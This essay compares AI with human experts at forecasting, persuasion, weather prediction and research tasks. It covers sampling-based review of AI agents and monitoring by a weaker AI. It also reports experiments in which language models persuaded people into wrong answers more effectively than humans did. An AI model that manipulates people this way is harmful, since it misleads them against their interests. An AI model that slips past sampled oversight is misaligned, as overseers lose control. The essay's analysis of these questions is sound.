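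But until recently, all the members of that group were people. In 2009 Bostrom could still write that every invention and theory had passed through a human intellect. Now that machines also produce new ideas, human brains no longer limit progress in the way he described. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that biology needn't limit what people can do. It also supports Bostrom's view that the brain was a limit, because people are getting past it by having machines do the thinking.

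### Directing work that nobody can follow

People can more plausibly claim a machine's results as their own if they remain in charge of it. They already direct a lot of work they can't understand. A patient chooses a surgeon without knowing how to operate, and a government commissions bridges without checking the engineers' calculations. They rely on track records, second opinions and legal liability, and they can usually tell whether the result is good. If a bridge carries traffic for years, that is strong evidence that its engineers were competent.

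Specifying what one wants is harder than it looks. Narayanan and Kapoor note that when people hire an outside firm to write software, much of the effort goes into specifying it. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of specifying tasks and controlling AI. They also warn against making a person approve every action, because the person either approves them without real scrutiny or works so slowly that competitors with fewer safeguards win.

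Suppose 100 agents each take an action every ten seconds, or 36,000 actions an hour in total. A reviewer who spends ten seconds on each action can check 360 an hour, or 1 per cent. If one action in every 100 contains the same fault, the reviewer will see three or four examples an hour and can have it fixed. But if a single action would wipe out the company's records, there is a 99 per cent chance that the reviewer will not check it.

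For this reason, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer controls that don't require a person to follow each step. Engineers can give an agent access only to the files its job requires, make its actions reversible, or install circuit breakers that stop everything when some measurement passes a safe limit. A simpler and more reliable AI can monitor a more capable one and alert a person when something looks wrong. With good backups, the company could recover its records even if nobody noticed the disastrous action in time.

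Oversight can fail even when people are capable of understanding the work. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool by the medical software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its clues was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly detecting sepsis that doctors had already found. This mistake is easy to understand once someone points it out, but it was hard to find among the many clues the tool used.

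Directing a machine is harder when nobody can judge the result. If an AI recommends a pension system that will take 40 years to evaluate, a government has to decide before it knows whether the system works, and it may not be able to follow the AI's reasoning. It could ask a second AI to criticise the first, but two models trained on similar data may make the same mistake. The government would still make the decision, but with little to go on beyond how reliable the AI had been on questions that could be checked sooner.

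## How far machines have passed people, and where the world sets the limit

A government that relies on an AI's track record needs to know how good any record could be, because some questions stay uncertain however well anyone thinks about them. On this basis, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly teams with simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

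They gave irreducible error, which no reasoner could remove, as their reason. They think it is high in both areas and that human performance is already "essentially near that limit".

The AI Futures Project agrees that such a limit exists but sees no reason to put it at the human level. Besides Alexander's point that life on the savanna never rewarded such skills, it argues that better forecasters keep overtaking the best ones. In 1980, professional pundits would have seemed the best forecasters available. Since then, the psychologist Philip Tetlock has identified "superforecasters", ordinary people with unusually good records, and teams of them have done better still.

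This history shows that people could easily mistake the best forecasters of their own time for the best possible. It doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who count better methods and tools as part of human ability. The AI Futures Project concedes that forecasting may not have much room left for improvement, and that its opponents chose a good example.

### The best possible forecast

The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting, shows what irreducible error means. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the true chance of an event is *p* and the forecast is *q*, the expected score is

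(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

A forecaster's expected Brier score has two parts, one from error in the stated probability and one from the uncertainty of the event itself. A forecaster can reduce the first part to zero by giving the right probability, but can't change the second. For an event with a true chance of 70 per cent, the second part is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so even a perfect forecaster expects to score 0.21. Someone who says 60 per cent expects 0.22, and someone who says 50 per cent expects 0.25.

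The "true chance" of an event depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose a party wins 70 per cent of a certain kind of election, and a careful survey would show that it has a 95 per cent chance in half of them and a 45 per cent chance in the other half. A forecaster without the survey can't expect to do better than a Brier score of 0.21. With the survey, the expected score falls to about 0.15, so part of the error that seemed irreducible came from missing information.

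A machine could beat people who reason perfectly if it finds facts that they miss. Forecasting scores can't show how much the world limits prediction, because they depend on how hard the questions are. Alexander points out in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are about whether the sun will rise. Researchers can only compare forecasters with one another on the same questions.

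### Ten bots against ten professionals

Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares a team of ten AI programs, or bots, with a team of ten professional forecasters. The *FutureEval Spring Results* describe the early 2026 comparison, in which both teams answered 99 questions on subjects such as elections, petrol prices and company filings. Metaculus chose the ten bots by their results on other questions, so that luck on these 99 couldn't get a bot onto the team. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it, while the bots had an hour and a half and couldn't see what the professionals had said. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

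The score for a yes-or-no question is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

where both probabilities are the ones the teams gave to what actually happened. Zero means a tie, and a negative score means that the professionals did better. The right-hand column of the table converts each average into an example: the probability the bots would have given to the actual outcome if the professionals had given it 70 per cent.

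| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' probability, if professionals said 70% |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | 62.5% |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | 64.0% |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | 58.6% |
| April to June 2025 | −20.03 | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) provides the last result, which covers questions from May to August. The professionals' lead of 0.26 points is far too small to count as a win. With a p-value of 0.935, the margin of error must be about six points either way, so either team could really have been several points better. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, down from nine of ten in the spring.

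AI did better in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest, where AI systems took the top two places in September, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). No AI had won the Cup before, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026), and the best AI in the previous Cup had come third.

Cup rankings depend on participation as well as accuracy, because points add up over many questions and a program can keep answering them. In the spring Cup, a simple bot that Metaculus built on Claude 4.5 Sonnet ranked 33rd against 1,130 people, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. It also ranked 33rd against only the 54 people who had answered more than three quarters of the questions, so nearly everyone it beat had skipped at least a quarter of them. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) compares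 Cup results to exhibition matches, though they helped persuade him that AI was now close to the best human forecasters. A year earlier, he had written that AI couldn't compete with them.

A third comparison, between AI systems and superforecasters, also came out roughly level. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. But the superforecasters had last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions.

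One AI program's success at forecasting company earnings is weaker evidence for AI than it seems. Roberts (2026), in *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street*, found that a program from the start-up Samaya forecast earnings more accurately than analysts 40 times out of 50. But in a typical quarter, about 75% of large American companies report higher earnings than analysts expected, so anyone who added a cent to every analyst estimate would come closer than the analysts about 37 times out of 50.

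### What a tie can mean

The teams would tie if both had reached the limit set by irreducible error, but also if the bots were still improving and happened to be level with the professionals in 2026. In the first case, the score should stay near zero in 2027 however good the models become, while in the second, the bots should move ahead.

Results from a single season can't settle this, because small differences in skill are hard to detect. Suppose each event has a 70 per cent chance of happening, and one forecaster always says 70 while another always says 60. The first forecaster's Brier score is better by 0.07 when the event happens and worse by 0.13 when it doesn't, which gives an average advantage of 0.01 per question. It would take about 340 questions for that advantage to be twice its standard error, and Metaculus had 99 in the spring.

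Some evidence suggests the bots have not reached the limit. In the spring, the two best bots did better as a team than the best one alone, which couldn't happen reliably if the best one were already making perfect forecasts. De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, lists faults that developers could fix. Bots can't open some web pages that people can read, and they are sometimes overconfident or misapply the rules of probability. He thinks AI's judgement is generally worse than people's because it lacks what people learn from living, but he now considers judgement less important to forecasting than he used to. People often rely on judgement when proper analysis would take too long, and an AI can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week, such as reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

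The best evidence for a shared ceiling comes from a critic of ForecastBench. Some ForecastBench questions give forecasters the current price from a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) tested whether any forecaster had improved on that price. Among the forecasters with enough results to test, 442 did worse than the price, and none reliably did better. The superforecasters and an AI system from Cassi came closest.

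The price may already contain nearly everything anyone could know. But the test had to be strict, because with 527 forecasters, about 13 would seem to beat the price by luck at the usual threshold, even if none had any real skill beyond it. That strictness also makes a small real advantage hard to detect. And forecasters who stay close to the price will get similar scores whether or not they could have done better without it.

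*AI is not normal technology* argued that Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about forecasting and persuasion were already false or soon would be. On forecasting, that was premature. AI has won an open contest, but it hasn't clearly beaten a team of professionals, which is the comparison Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. Their explanation that people were near the limit in 2025 is weaker than their prediction, because if it were right, AI should not have gained almost 20 points on people within a year.

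Machines would have a practical advantage over human forecasters even if the two always remained equally accurate. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks to answer a question. An organisation that could afford ten human forecasts a year could get thousands from a machine.

### Changing minds and acting against one's interests

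Randomness does not stop a persuader from convincing everyone, so persuasion has no equivalent of the Brier score limit of 0.21. The claim that people are near the limit of persuasion therefore depends on how firmly listeners resist.

Several experiments in 2025 compared how persuasive AI and people are. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and colleagues had 900 Americans debate a topic online with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and politics. When GPT-4 had these facts, it was more persuasive than people in 64 per cent of the comparisons that weren't ties. Without them, it was about as persuasive as people.

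In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin and colleagues had Americans talk to a chatbot before the 2024 presidential election. The chatbot argued for one of the candidates. When it argued for Kamala Harris, it moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of professional campaign advertisements that researchers had tested in earlier elections. But an advertisement lasts half a minute and can't answer questions. A fairer comparison would be with a skilled canvasser who had the same time to talk.

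In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain to find out what makes a chatbot persuasive. Special training increased a model's effect by up to 51 per cent, and instructions about how to argue by up to 27 per cent. The most effective approach was to pack the conversation with facts and evidence. But the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

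*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel) combined seven earlier studies, with about 17,000 participants, and found no significant overall difference in persuasiveness between AI and people. Many of those studies used older models or a single written message, which gives a model no chance to respond to objections.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about getting people to act against their own interests, as a fraudster does. None of this tests that prediction, because a voter who moves 4 points on a scale gives up nothing and may have learned something useful.

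In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger and colleagues paid people for correct answers in a quiz while a persuader tried to talk them into either the right answer or a wrong one. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who could earn a bonus for succeeding. When persuaders argued for wrong answers, Claude reduced participants' accuracy by about 15 percentage points and the human persuaders reduced it by about 8, so participants who faced Claude earned less.

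This is evidence against the prediction, but it isn't decisive. The human persuaders were motivated members of the public, and a professional salesman might have done better. The sums were also small. Most importantly, participants who chose a wrong answer were trying to serve their own interests and believed it was right. Persuading someone to knowingly give away their savings would be much harder. Researchers can't ethically run that experiment, so the strongest form of the prediction may stay untested.

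A program can do more harm than a person without being more persuasive. If a fraudster can hold 30 conversations a day and one in 1,000 succeeds, he finds a victim about once a month. An equally convincing program that holds a million conversations a day finds 1,000 victims daily.

### A limit that moved

Hurricane forecasting is a field where experts with good tools seemed close to the limit. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center have satellites, aircraft that fly into storms and some of the best computer simulations in the world. Their forecasts had improved for decades, mostly in small steps.

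Google DeepMind then trained a model on past weather and storms. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026) reports that its three-day forecasts are, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day ones. The hurricane specialist Michael Lowry compared it with the center's official forecasts in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026). For the 2026 season's storms up to 6 September, the model predicted strength about as well as the official forecasts did and predicted paths better, with errors up to 30 per cent smaller at five days.

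These results cover only part of one Atlantic hurricane season, which usually peaks around 10 September. But the center's forecasters have had AI models to help them since June 2025, and the model alone still predicted storms' paths better than they did. Some of the error that looked irreducible in 2024 came from the methods people were using.

Weather forecasting still has a limit because weather is chaotic, which means that tiny differences grow into large ones. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz noticed this in 1961, when he restarted a computer simulation of weather from a printed number. The computer had stored 0.506127, but the printout showed only 0.506. The new simulation stayed close to the original for a while and then became completely different.

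Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days, and the forecast becomes useless once the error is about 1,000 times what it is at the start with today's measurements. Ten doublings multiply the error by 1,024, so forecasts are useful for about 20 days. Measuring the starting weather twice as accurately would leave room for one more doubling, which adds only two days. Adding another 20 days would require measurements about 1,000 times as accurate.

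The real situation is worse, as Lorenz later argued, because small features change faster than large ones. A thunderstorm can form within an hour, whereas a large weather system takes days. Suppose that measuring features of one size gives five days of useful forecasts, measuring features half as big adds two and a half days, and each further halving adds half as much again. The total is

5 + 2½ + 1¼ + … = 10 days

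and no instrument could extend it further. Meteorologists often put the real limit for day-to-day weather at around two weeks.

A more intelligent forecaster can't overcome this limit. It could get closer to it by making better use of the measurements, as DeepMind's model did, or by designing better instruments. Even then, it would know no more than anyone else about whether a hurricane will strike Miami on a particular day next year.

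Elections have a further complication, since people can react to a forecast. If everyone hears that a party is certain to win, some of its supporters may stay at home.

### Uneven results within one job

Even within one job, AI succeeds far more often at some tasks than at others. OpenAI reported results from its own staff's work in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). In October 2026, its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs (watching a model's progress as it learns and spotting problems), but only 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

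These figures depend on which tasks the researchers gave the agents. As agents improve, people probably give them harder work, which would hide some of the improvement. Staff may also hand over routine monitoring but only the most awkward serving problems. The figures don't include a success rate for people, who sometimes fail at such tasks too.

An agent that usually fails can still save time. If a task would take a person *T* hours, the agent succeeds with probability *s*, and checking its work takes *c* hours, the average saving is

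*s* × *T* − *c*

If a person has to start again whenever an AI agent fails at a three-hour task, and checking the agent's work takes half an hour, an agent that succeeds 79 per cent of the time saves almost two hours on average. One that succeeds 25 per cent of the time saves a quarter of an hour. If checking takes an hour, using the second agent adds a quarter of an hour on average. How far machines can replace people in a job therefore depends partly on how easily people can recognise good work.

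### Where machines get furthest ahead

Machines' largest leads over people seem to be associated with three features of a task. Clear feedback quickly shows a machine whether it was right, and simulation that takes little computing lets it practise millions of times. Some problems also reward searching through a great many possibilities, which machines do very fast. The table compares five kinds of task on these features.

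| Task | Clear feedback | Cheap simulation | Rewards long search | Machines compared with people, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | at the end of each game | yes | yes | far ahead |
| Mathematical proof | as soon as a checker runs | not needed | yes | ahead on some famous problems |
| Hurricane paths | within days | partly | little | ahead |
| World events | after weeks or months | no | little | about level with the best |
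| Folding laundry | within minutes | poor | little | behind |

The pattern is suggestive, but five tasks are few, and people noticed the features after seeing where machines did well. Having many past cases may also help, as in hurricane forecasting. One storm gives dozens of chances to compare a forecast position with a real one, and the records go back decades. By contrast, the United States has held only 20 presidential elections since the Second World War.

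OpenAI's results don't entirely fit the pattern. Code that serves models is easy to run and time, so agents should get clear feedback on it. Perhaps the faults that matter appear only when the code runs on thousands of machines with real users, where an agent can't safely experiment.

A task also has to leave room for improvement. Noughts and crosses has clear feedback, takes almost no computing power to simulate, and is small enough for a program to search completely. Yet the best program can only draw with a careful ten-year-old, because the child already plays perfectly. A machine that sees only past results can't beat a person at roulette either, because past results on a fair wheel don't help predict the next number. Chess turned out to have enormous room for improvement beyond the best human players, and nobody could have measured that room by studying those players.

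Clear feedback will be hardest to get on some of the questions governments most need answered. Alexander lists conditional forecasts, such as how a Democratic victory would change the chance of a stock market crash, among the remaining challenges for AI. If the Democrats lose, nobody can score the forecast. If they win and the market crashes, nobody can tell whether it would have crashed anyway. People have always had this problem when learning from history, and a machine trained on the same history has it too.
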